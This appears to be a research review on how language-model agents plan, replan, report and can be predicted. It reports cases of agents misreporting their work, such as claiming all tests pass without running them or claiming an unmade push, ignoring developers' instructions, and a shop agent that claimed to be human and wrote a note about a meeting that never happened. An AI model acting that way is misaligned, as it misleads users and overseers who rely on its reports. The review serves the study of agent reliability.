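The costs on the right are the text the agent has to write, the time this takes, and the harm from changing its plan too often. The paper assumes that this harm grows with how often the agent plans and shrinks as the plans get better, but does not calculate it.

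They tested this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. Their first agents used Llama-3.3-70B without further training. Some never planned, while others planned at every step or at fixed intervals. They also trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress in the game.

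| Model | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 8B, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 8B, trained | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The untrained model did best when it planned every four steps, though the differences are small. In Tileworld, the trade-off between bold and cautious agents depended on how long planning took. Crafter pauses while the agent thinks, so replanning takes no game time, yet the model still did slightly worse when it planned at every step than when it planned every four.

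Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to instability, and a second test supports that explanation. Agents had to find a route through a network while seeing only the part near them. The agent that planned at every step returned most often to the place it had just left, and the agent that never planned also did so frequently. Keeping a plan for a few steps made the agent's movements more consistent. This is close to Bratman's defense of commitment, except that here commitment protects the agent from its own changes of mind as well as saving effort.

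The best planning frequency depends on the model and the task. In the same network test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or with roughly one at the start. Llama 8B got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. When told to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never.

Training changed this. The two trained 8B agents in the last two rows of the table learned from the same actions, but only one also saw the plans written between them, and it scored much higher. When agents were trained by reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, the one that could plan scored lower (0.210) than the one that could not (0.274). When the researchers penalized the trained agent for the length of its plans, it planned less and its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had absorbed some of the planning into its weights, which would make written plans useful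 in training but less necessary afterwards.

The trained agent still rarely finished a plan. GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, rated 20% of the agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and 41% of its replacements as justified. Paglieri and colleagues treat completed plans and justified replacements as separate groups, but they may overlap because the judge was told to count a replacement as justified if the old plan was complete. A large share of the plans, perhaps half, seem to have been neither completed nor dropped for a good reason.

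In more predictable settings, an agent may need to replan much less. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares two agents on well-defined tasks that require a series of calls to data tools. One plans a single step at a time, while the other writes a complete plan and revises it only when needed. They were equally accurate, and according to a survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the agent with the complete plan used a third to half as many tokens. That agent works much as Shakey did. Agre and Chapman's objection to replanning only after something goes wrong is weaker when a failed database call does no damage.

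Replanning time matters again for robots. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) limits both the text and the delay of each planner call, because a robot cannot act while it waits. One way to save time is to call the planner only when progress stalls. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this averaged 0.2 to 2 calls per task, depending on the network that moved the robot, compared with 57 to 110 when a model checked progress every five steps.

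Replanning occurred in 41% of runs with OpenVLA, the least capable of the three networks, and 47% of those runs succeeded. With the strongest network, it occurred in 11% of runs, and 61% of those succeeded. The figures show that replanning can be rare, but they don't measure how much each new plan helped, because some of these runs might have recovered without one.

### Changing a plan during a run

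Paglieri and colleagues also let a person replace the trained agent's plans while it played Crafter. In one case, the person told the agent to move into a cave and seal itself in with a stone block for the night, which no agent had done during training. With human plans, the agent eventually collected a diamond and completed the game, which the researchers never saw it do on its own. The untrained model and the one trained only by imitation followed human plans less reliably.

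This is good evidence that the written plan influenced the agent, because the new behavior came from the person's text. But the complete game took about 20 attempts, and because the person was trying to give good advice, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have rejected a foolish plan. One of the agent's own plans failed because it included crafting an item without checking that a furnace was nearby. In STRIPS, the furnace would have been a precondition for that step.

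Coding agents sometimes fail to follow good advice. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* examines cases in which an agent solved a problem on its own but failed when an advisor program intervened. In nearly all of them, the advice agreed with the known correct patch and arrived in time, but the agent did not follow it properly. In one case, the monitor detected that the agent had been reading files for a long time without changing anything, but the agent carried out only part of the advisor's suggestion. The study recommends training agents on runs that include such interventions, which fits Paglieri and colleagues' finding that the ability to follow a new plan depends on training.

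Replacing good guidance with bad guidance tests more directly whether the guidance controls what an agent does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot controlled by a network that writes out its reasoning before the robot moves. At every decision, the experimenters swapped the names of objects in that reasoning but left the person's instruction unchanged. This harmed the robot's performance more than six other ways of corrupting the text, so the robot evidently relied on which object its reasoning named.

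They also did the reverse, giving the robot an instruction that named the wrong object and reasoning written for the correct one. If the robot succeeds, it has followed the reasoning rather than the instruction.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) applies the same logic to agents' plans, memories and constraints. Its experiments remove, scramble or replace the information that should decide an action, and also change irrelevant details. An agent that uses the information should respond to the first kind of change and ignore the second. Agents with structured records of their reasons and memories passed these tests more often than versions with parts removed or versions that chose actions highly randomly. The agents in these tests chose from a short list of actions, which is simpler than a long coding task.

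A similar test of a plan with many steps would need several versions of the text. Mehta and Datta removed the agent's whole plan from its history, and they say that separating the effect of the plan's content from the effect of its length would require filler of equal length, shuffled plans and paraphrases. An agent that uses the plan's meaning should act the same way after a paraphrase. If it also uses the order of the steps, shuffling them should change its actions, unless the right order is obvious from the task.

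## Records of coding agents in everyday use

In an experiment, the agent usually gets a fixed task and works alone. When developers use an agent in their own projects, they watch it, correct it and change their minds about what they want. Records of this work show how agents treat their plans under ordinary but uncontrolled conditions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used such records in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* to test Suchman's view of plans, including her point that people use plans to explain what they have already done. They analyzed 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions.

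The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool and published the logs with their code. The tool records which lines of each saved change the agent wrote and which a person wrote. These developers are early adopters, so they may not be typical. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release of the collection, which has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions.

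### Plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three records from each session. The *plan* consists of the steps the agent said it would take, in prose or in a task list. The *log* is the list of tool calls, which the scaffold records as the agent makes them. The *report* is the agent's last message.

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the planned steps from the agent's prose and the individual claims from its report. Simple rules then assigned every planned step, tool call and claim to one of six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and other agents) and OTHER. Each session became three sequences of types, P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report.

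The formulas use the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences, which is the longest series of types that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Vertical bars denote the number of items in a sequence.

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

omission = 1 − (number of actions in L that match a claim in R) / |L|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 if it contains none of it. Omission is the share of actions that the report leaves out. Each claim in the report can match only one action, and it must match that particular action, not just its type. Repair is positive if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

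The following invented session shows how the measures work. A developer asks an agent to correct the date format in exported files.

| Record | Content | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the export code, change the date format there, run the tests | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | Read the export code, run the tests, read a settings file, change the date format in the settings file, read that file again | READ, EXECUTE, READ, WRITE, READ |
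| Report | "I changed the date format and ran the tests." | WRITE, EXECUTE |

The log contains READ followed by WRITE, but no EXECUTE after the WRITE. It shares two of the plan's three steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. The report's two claims match two of the five actions, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. In order, the plan contains both of the report's types but the log contains only one, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

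Both claims in the report are true, but a reader would probably assume that the agent ran the tests after changing the format, as it had planned. The positive repair value reflects this. The agent also departed from its plan by changing a settings file instead of the export code, but the measures miss this because both changes count as WRITE.

### What the sessions contained

Only 2,646 sessions had both a log and a plan that the model could find. In these, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and average divergence was 0.357. Oota and colleagues' experiments used a stricter measure, in which a single missing step broke a plan, so their agents may seem less faithful by comparison. By that measure, an agent with a 72.3% chance of carrying out each step would follow only about 14% of six-step plans.

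Divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider the interval narrow enough to conclude that there was no relationship. That seems a little too confident, since the interval includes odds of a later correction about a quarter lower or a third higher.

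Changes to saved code also don't show every correction. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it in roughly half of their turns, and the agent may fix a problem before anyone saves the code. In a quarter of the sessions in their newer release, people wrote all the saved code themselves and used the agent for other work, such as explaining code or finding bugs. A departure from the plan could cause trouble in such a session, but the saved code would contain none of the agent's lines for anyone to correct.

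The reports mentioned 9.4% of the agents' actions on average. Much of this omission is unavoidable because each claim can match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which can cover at most 6.8% of 59 actions.

The comparison also measures the last message against the log of the whole session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose data include an early version of SWE-chat, reports a median of five user messages in Claude Code sessions. If the last message covers only the last of five requests, it will omit most of the log even if it describes that request in full.

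In another test, a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone. It scored 0.202 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The reports' omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed the agent's code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's result on repair bears most directly on Suchman's account. Repair is positive when a report resembles the plan more than the log. Across the 2,327 sessions for which they could calculate it, the median was zero and 38.7% of the values were positive, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But repair rose with divergence between plan and log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and were usually closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it.

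### Why the results seem to support Suchman

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich see support for two parts of Suchman's account. Agents regularly left planned steps undone, and this did not make later corrections more likely. Both findings are to be expected if a plan is something to draw on and a sensible agent drops the steps it no longer needs.

They also interpret the rise in repair as the kind of after-the-fact reconstruction Suchman described, calling the report "where situated action gets narrated back into a plan". Suchman had to infer this from conversations and examples, but an agent leaves a plan, a report and an independent log that a program can compare across thousands of sessions.

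They caution that the result does not show an intention to mislead, or that the reports are wrong about outcomes. They leave open whether the cause is training that favors coherent stories, a habit of using the plan to organize a summary, or something else.

### Plan and log on both sides of the correlation

The correlation between divergence and repair is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because both measures are calculated from the same plan and log. If divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order. Anything the report shares with the plan is then also in the log, so repair cannot be positive, whatever the agent wrote.

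If the agent in the invented session had run the tests once more at the end, divergence would fall from 0.33 to 0 and repair from 0.5 to 0, with no change to the plan or the report. Across many sessions, such differences in the logs would make the two measures correlate even if agents always wrote their reports in the same way.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, and the relationship barely changed. That rules out a simple effect of length, but both measures still use the plan and log. They could have shuffled the reports among the sessions and recalculated the correlation, but they report no such comparison. If reports from unrelated sessions produced nearly the same figure, the original correlation would reveal little about how agents describe their work.

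The way they assigned types may add to the problem. Their rules classified plans and reports by wording, but tool calls by the tool and command. Suppose an agent plans to "test the settings", does so by reading a file, and then reports that it tested them. If the word "test" leads to the label EXECUTE, the plan and the report will match each other but not the READ in the log. The session would show both divergence and repair, although the agent did what it planned and described it accurately.

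### What six types can show

Six action types are too few to identify most planned steps. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another has followed its plan by this measure, as in the invented session. A long log can also match a short plan by chance. The median plan had six steps, and a log of 59 random actions, with all six types equally likely, would contain any given six-step plan in the right order about 94% of the time.

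Real agents don't choose types equally often, so a plan that includes an uncommon type is harder to match by chance. Still, low divergence in a long session is poor evidence that the agent used its plan. The opposite measure, the share of actions that were not in any plan, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It averaged 87%, but an agent that carried out six planned steps among 59 actions would score 90%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly decline to treat this share as a measure of improvisation.

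It is also unclear what should count as an agent's plan. In 535 sessions, the agent wrote both a task list and a prose plan, and the agreement between them scored 0.275, where 1 is complete agreement. The task lists usually came early and followed the user's request. The prose plans usually came after the agent had read some code, and they described its next few steps. The study combined the two into one plan, so an agent that openly revised its first idea after reading the code could appear to have abandoned the original steps.

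Users can change the plan too. If a developer tells an agent to skip planned tests, the agent will leave that step undone. The measures can't distinguish these cases from those in which the agent changed course on its own.

The results on divergence and repair exclude sessions without a stated plan, which make up more than half of the sessions that had a log. Agents probably write plans more often for some kinds of work than for others. Anthropic now leaves its task-list tools off by default for newer models, so sessions with written plans may become less typical.

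### The measure that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand the two tasks that relied on a language model's judgment. The first, finding planned steps in prose, worked fairly well. Of the 171 steps the model extracted from 50 passages, 138 were actually in the text.

The second judgment was whether the log supported a claim in the report. The model and the human check agreed on only 55 of 99 claims (kappa 0.185). The model counted 67% of the claims as supported, while the human check counted 36%. The study therefore draws no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support.

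The same matching step affects the omission figures, because the model handled about half of the claims. The paper argues that lenient matching can only make reports look more complete than they are. That is a good reason to trust the general finding of heavy omission, but the figures for individual sessions may be unreliable.

In one claim that failed the human check, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. In another, an agent said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log contained only file reads, three edits and a command that displays what has changed. In their reports, these agents may have drifted toward a plan, or they may have claimed success too soon. Either would make a report resemble the plan, because a plan usually lists the steps needed for success.

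A researcher could separate these explanations by having an agent, after it finishes its work, write one report with the plan in its context and another with the plan removed. If only the first report was biased toward the plan, the text of the plan would be the cause. This effect would still differ somewhat from what Suchman described, because a person can compose a plan after acting without having written one before.

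### Reports that developers disputed

Tang and colleagues studied sessions from the developers' side. They combined 14,789 sessions from another logging tool with 5,785 from SWE-chat, so their findings are not independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer's later messages showed that something had gone wrong. It found 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

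In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success or completion too early. One developer asked an agent to check a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place and the feature was complete. In the next message, the developer reported an error caused by a missing database column. Either the agent had checked the items badly or the list had left out something the feature needed. Either way, the completed list was poor evidence that the software worked.

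Agents also disregarded some developers' instructions about how to use plans, such as to reuse an existing to-do list or to mark a task as done only after the developer had approved it. Sometimes they did so even after repeated objections. Tang and colleagues count these cases among violations of explicit instructions, which occurred in 38.33% of episodes, but give no separate figure for to-do lists.

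The study counted only problems that developers noticed and mentioned. It left out accurate reports and false ones that nobody caught, so these percentages don't measure how often reports are false.

False reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of problems per user message was falling, so a larger share need not mean that agents misreported more often. The increase was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone. False reports made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly from the later months, so some of the apparent growth may reflect the change in tools.

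### A shop agent and its notes

A coding session usually ends within hours, but an agent that works for weeks has to carry its plans across a history that may not fit into its context. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, run a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service. It had tools for keeping notes on things such as the shop's balances and expected cash flow, because the full record of its work would have been too long for it to read.

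The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and they persuaded the agent to give them many discount codes. One employee questioned whether it made sense to offer an employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. The agent agreed and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify prices and end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Bratman and his co-authors argued that a plan is useful partly because it rules out options before the agent weighs them. This plan did not rule out discounts in that way. Customers kept asking for them, and the agent apparently considered their requests afresh. Anthropic suggests that the model's training to be helpful made it too willing to agree, and says that learning and memory were substantial difficulties. It does not say whether the plan was in the agent's notes, so the agent may have either forgotten the plan or remembered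 it and failed to act on it.

The notes could also be wrong. For about a day, the agent claimed to be a human who could deliver products in person. It then wrote a note about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. According to the note, the staff told the agent that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

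The invented meeting gave a tidy explanation for behavior that Anthropic could not fully explain. This explanation resembles the sensible advice that Garfinkel's students found in random answers, except that the agent also invented the evidence. An agent that later relied on such a note could not tell from the note alone that it was false, and would have to check another record, such as the messages it had sent.

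Giving an agent a longer context instead of notes can cause a different problem. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on those models, describes an agent playing a Pokémon game. As its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the shop experiment, in which the agent used newer models and had a customer database, better research tools and a way to set reminders. It also gained a manager, another Claude agent that set sales targets and whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also gave up revenue. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as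 it refused them.

A fixed procedure for new products seems to have worked better. The agent now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic describes this as forcing the agent to follow procedures and counts it among the most effective changes. But the procedure was an instruction in the prompt, not an enforced plan, so the model could still have skipped the checks. The models and tools also changed, so it is unclear how much the procedure contributed to the shop's better results.

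## What this means for predicting an agent's behavior

A developer who leaves a coding agent to work overnight might want to predict its next action, its whole sequence of actions, or the outcome, such as whether the bug is fixed by morning. A method that predicts one of these well may not predict the others well.

One Tower of Hanoi program looks at the disks before each move, so anyone who knows its rule and can see the disks can predict its next move. If a child keeps moving disks while the program works, nobody can predict its path without also predicting the child, but the program will still solve the puzzle once the child stops. An agent's steps can also be easier to predict than its results. It might always read the code, patch it and run the tests, yet fix only half the bugs.

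The situated-action critique is mainly about the path an agent takes. If the critique is right, a plan is a poor guide to the agent's exact steps, but the agent may still reliably reach the same end, just as Agre's three walkers all reached the subway station.

### How much repeated runs differ

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the consistency of outcomes and paths separately. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

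C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in five out of ten scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, because its outcome is perfectly predictable.

One way to compare the order of actions in two runs is to count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests. In another run, it reads a file, runs the tests, reads a second file, edits that one and runs the tests again. Two insertions turn the shorter sequence into the longer one, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If both runs fix the bug, their outcomes are still identical.

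Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of new releases had improved reliability much less than accuracy. Their reliability score also covers things such as how well an agent copes with faulty tools, so this result alone does not show that agents' paths are still erratic.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models each attempt 19 short office tasks ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Across runs, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87. The details that agents supplied to the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored only 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word.

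Consistency in the details didn't predict success, and much of the variation in them was harmless. For example, "Alice" and "alice" counted as different even when the search tool treated them alike. Consistency in the tools did predict success. An agent succeeded in 90.2% of runs where its tool sequences were most alike, compared with 61.2% where they were less alike. Part of this link comes from the scoring, since a run that omits a necessary tool both differs from the others and counts as wrong.

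The wording of the task also mattered. The consistency of the details was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clearer ones. A user can therefore make an agent somewhat more predictable by making a more specific request.

Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggests that a monitor could check only those. This advice probably won't carry over to long tasks. Even the tasks rated hard took about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could begin to differ. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

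Some variation arises because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn off this randomness, but *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that runs may still diverge because tools return different results or because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A small difference enters the context and can affect every later choice.

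Outcomes can vary less than paths, but they aren't fixed either, as Liu and colleagues found when they repeated runs with the same plan.

### The stated plan as a forecast

A plan that an agent writes before it starts work looks like a forecast of the steps it will take. Oota and colleagues' results on unenforced plans let us estimate how accurate that forecast is. The calculation below uses their percentages but is not their own.

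DeepSeek-V4's record on shorter ALFWorld plans was close to that of an agent with an 80% chance of keeping each step. In general, if that chance is s, regardless of what happened at the other steps, the agent keeps a whole plan of n steps with probability

P = sⁿ

so the rate per step is s = P^(1/n). Oota and colleagues grouped plans by length, so the table assumes typical lengths of 4.5, 6.5 and 9 steps. The last column is the forecast from a constant rate of 0.80 on ALFWorld and 0.92 on WebArena, the rates implied by the shortest plans shown.

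| Model and benchmark | Steps in plan | Plans kept | Implied rate per step | Constant-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, ALFWorld | 4–5 | 36.7% | 0.80 | 37% |
| | 6–7 | 21.4% | 0.79 | 23% |
| | 8–10 | 0% | 0 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, ALFWorld | 4–5 | 36.5% | 0.80 | 37% |
| | 6–7 | 9.5% | 0.70 | 23% |
| | 8–10 | 1.2% | 0.61 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4, WebArena | 4–5 | 68.7% | 0.92 | 69% |
| | 6–7 | 64.1% | 0.93 | 58% |
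| | 8–10 | 45.0% | 0.92 | 47% |

The constant rate fits DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld except for plans of eight to ten steps, none of which the agent kept. This is weak evidence against a constant rate, because DeepSeek-V4 wrote few plans of that length. If there were only five, a constant rate of 0.80 would produce no kept plans about half the time.

The constant rate fails more clearly for Qwen3.6, which kept less than half as many six- and seven-step plans as predicted. The assumed lengths can't explain this, because its rate per step would still fall from 0.78 to 0.71 even if all of its plans in the 4–5 group had four steps and all those in the 6–7 group had seven.

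On WebArena, the constant rate works well for plans of up to ten steps but less well for longer ones. If those longer plans are typically 12 steps long, it predicts that DeepSeek-V4 will keep 37% of them. The agent kept about 25%, though the observed share varied widely between sets of runs.

The rate could fall even if the agent follows later steps as carefully as earlier ones. Agents probably write longer plans for harder tasks, and a long ALFWorld plan may contain more guesses about where things are. The calculation also ignores the possibility that keeping one step makes the agent more or less likely to keep the next. The rates describe these agents on these tasks, and applying them to a different model or to a plan of 30 steps would be unwise.

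Still, the figures show how a plan can be a fairly good guide to single steps and a bad one to the whole path.

A broken plan is also a poor predictor of whether the agent will complete its task. With a plan in its context, DeepSeek-V4 solved 48.0% of ALFWorld tasks but kept to only 27.4% of its plans. Even if it succeeded every time it kept to its plan, it must have solved at least 20% of the tasks after departing from its plan.

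Even if an agent follows its plan, the plan helps predict the agent's actions only if it improves on what anyone could guess from the task. One could test this by asking two groups of people to predict the actions and showing the plan to only one group.

### Asking for a forecast instead of a plan

Agents normally write plans to help them finish a task, and a plan that is good for that purpose may be a poor prediction. A good forecast would include the mistake an agent is about to make, which no sensible plan does.

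*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) describes a way to train agents to make forecasts. The agent sees a past run up to some cutoff and must list its next k actions. The correct answer is what the agent actually did next in that run, useful or not. This is hard because some of those actions were responses to results that came after the cutoff.

A second model can also make the prediction. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a model takes a web agent's history and proposed next action and predicts the rest of the run in a few sentences. It is instructed not to assume success and to be more tentative about later events. The forecasts are meant to steer the agent away from trouble, which makes them harder to test, because a predicted failure never happens if the warning works.

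For many users, a forecast of the outcome would be enough. An agent can supply one by stating how confident it is, and Rabanser and colleagues measure whether this stated confidence matches the results. They separately measure whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds in 77% of its tasks and always claims to be 77% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which results to check.

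### The environment, habits and past runs

Pengi's designers could predict many of its moves from the arrangement of blocks and bees. Agre and Horswill's lifeworld analysis extends this idea to people, whose routines depend on how they have arranged their surroundings. If you know that a shopper wants butter, you can predict that they will head for the dairy section, even if you know nothing about their plans.

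*EnvOS* (2026) contains an example of the same approach with a computer-use agent, which works through ordinary screens and forms. Claude Opus 5 had to complete a task in which a relevant fact changed partway through without notice. The final review page showed the current information in one version of the task but not in the other. The agent succeeded in all ten runs when the page showed the change and in none of the ten when it didn't.

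Knowing what the agent would see before it committed itself was enough to predict these outcomes, without knowing its plan. The test covered one model and one kind of change, but the difference was far too large to be chance. In a related test where the agent was notified of the change, it looked again at the page with the correct information in all seven successful runs, but not in the one failed run.

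A forecaster can also use a model's known trained habits, such as the order of phases in Devstral-small's runs, although these can change with every new model.

Past runs on similar tasks reflect both an agent's habits and its environment, so a forecaster can use them without separating the two. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses runs to examine how much of the outcome can be inferred from an agent's actions and the responses to them. It groups similar action-response pairs into states and treats each run as a route through a shared map of those states. One example maps 100 runs of a single retail task. If most runs that enter a certain state fail, a monitor could raise an alarm when a new run reaches it, whatever plan the agent has written.

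This method needs many runs and a stable task. It also needs the logs, since agents' own reports of their work are often unreliable. A small number of runs can easily be misleading, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% will succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If somebody changes the website or the model, the old runs may no longer be relevant.

### Predicting from the goal

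People often predict one another more simply, from their goals. If you know that a friend wants to catch the nine o'clock train, you expect her at the station before nine, even if you don't know how she will get there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what serves those desires.

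The intentional stance suits an agent that improvises, because an observer can use it to predict the outcome without predicting the steps the agent will take. It works less well if the agent pursues its goal unreliably or the observer assumes the wrong goal. Anthropic's shop agent was supposed to make money. An observer who expected it to please its customers would have predicted the discounts better, though observers can easily pick a goal that fits after seeing the behavior.

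Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' failures are consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the agent's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. An agent that always fails the same half of its tests and always passes the rest has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that passes each test half the time fails just as often overall, but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

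High error-incoherence does not mean that the outcome is hard to predict. On coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each unit test as passed or failed and use squared error. For a single test that the agent passes with probability p, their definitions imply

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that passes a test 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, but someone who predicts a pass will still be right 90% of the time. The measure describes only the agent's failures, which are exceptions to what it normally does.

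Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family attempted science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that called for longer reasoning or more actions, partly because those questions were harder. But among attempts at the same coding task, the half with more actions also had higher error-incoherence, though the two halves had similar average scores.

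An agent that has lost its way will often take more steps, so length may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. When models were told to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one of them. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, but that trend was noisy.

A simpler experiment trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved more at pursuing the right target than at pursuing it consistently. An observer could identify the goal of an agent like this and still be surprised by its mistakes.

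Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence is limited. All the tasks used for the main measure had known correct answers, and the researchers believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that an agent trained toward the wrong goal might pursue it quite consistently. The models also date from 2025. For now, the results are a good reason to expect an agent's goal to predict its behavior when things go well, and to be less confident that any goal explains a particular failure.

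Combining several attempts makes the result steadier. With o4-mini, averaging the answers from E attempts made the variance fall roughly as 1/E. Repeated attempts are easy with exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and try again.

### What users gain by approving a plan

Many products ask the user to approve a plan before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls this co-planning and distinguishes it from setting limits in advance, watching the agent work, and reviewing the results. Approval is a strong safeguard when people can recognize a good plan and the agent then carries it out, but either condition can fail.

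In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 248 people and a GPT-3.5-turbo assistant that handled six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan, then the scaffold went through it in order and the model turned each main step into a single tool call. This is plan enforcement, although the model still chose the details of each call. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

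The table covers the two groups who could not edit the plan. Experts had rated each plan from 1 to 5. The table gives both groups' trust levels where they differed.

| Task | Plan rating | Users who trusted the plan | Correct result, no checking | Correct result, user checks each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 80–89% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 78% | 72% |
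| TV repair booking | 3 | 90–97% | 44% | 42% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 95% | 89% |
| Return flight | 5 | 84–87% | 98% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 23% |

At least 79% of users trusted the plan for each task, including the currency task, whose plan never worked. That plan put both exchanges into one step, but the scaffold allowed only one tool call per step. The assistant had to follow the plan as written, so it made only one exchange.

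The plan for the trip to Japan had the opposite problem. Experts gave it full marks, but one step required the assistant to choose an itinerary, and it usually chose one that did not fit the request. Users could not prevent this by approving the plan, because the assistant made the choice later. Checking each action helped, but most users still ended up with the wrong trip.

He and colleagues count trust in any plan rated below 5 as a mistake. This seems too strict for the credit card task, where the imperfect plan usually produced the correct result. The ratings measured the plan's quality, but the users had to judge whether carrying it out could produce the right outcome, and the table shows that these can be quite different.

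Letting users edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Edits raised the success rate of the currency task from zero to 10–13%, but they lowered the average rating of all three perfect plans. For the alarms, the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. GPT-3.5-turbo is now very old, and nobody in the simulation stood to lose money. Newer models should write fewer plans with obvious faults, but this could make the remaining faults harder to spot.

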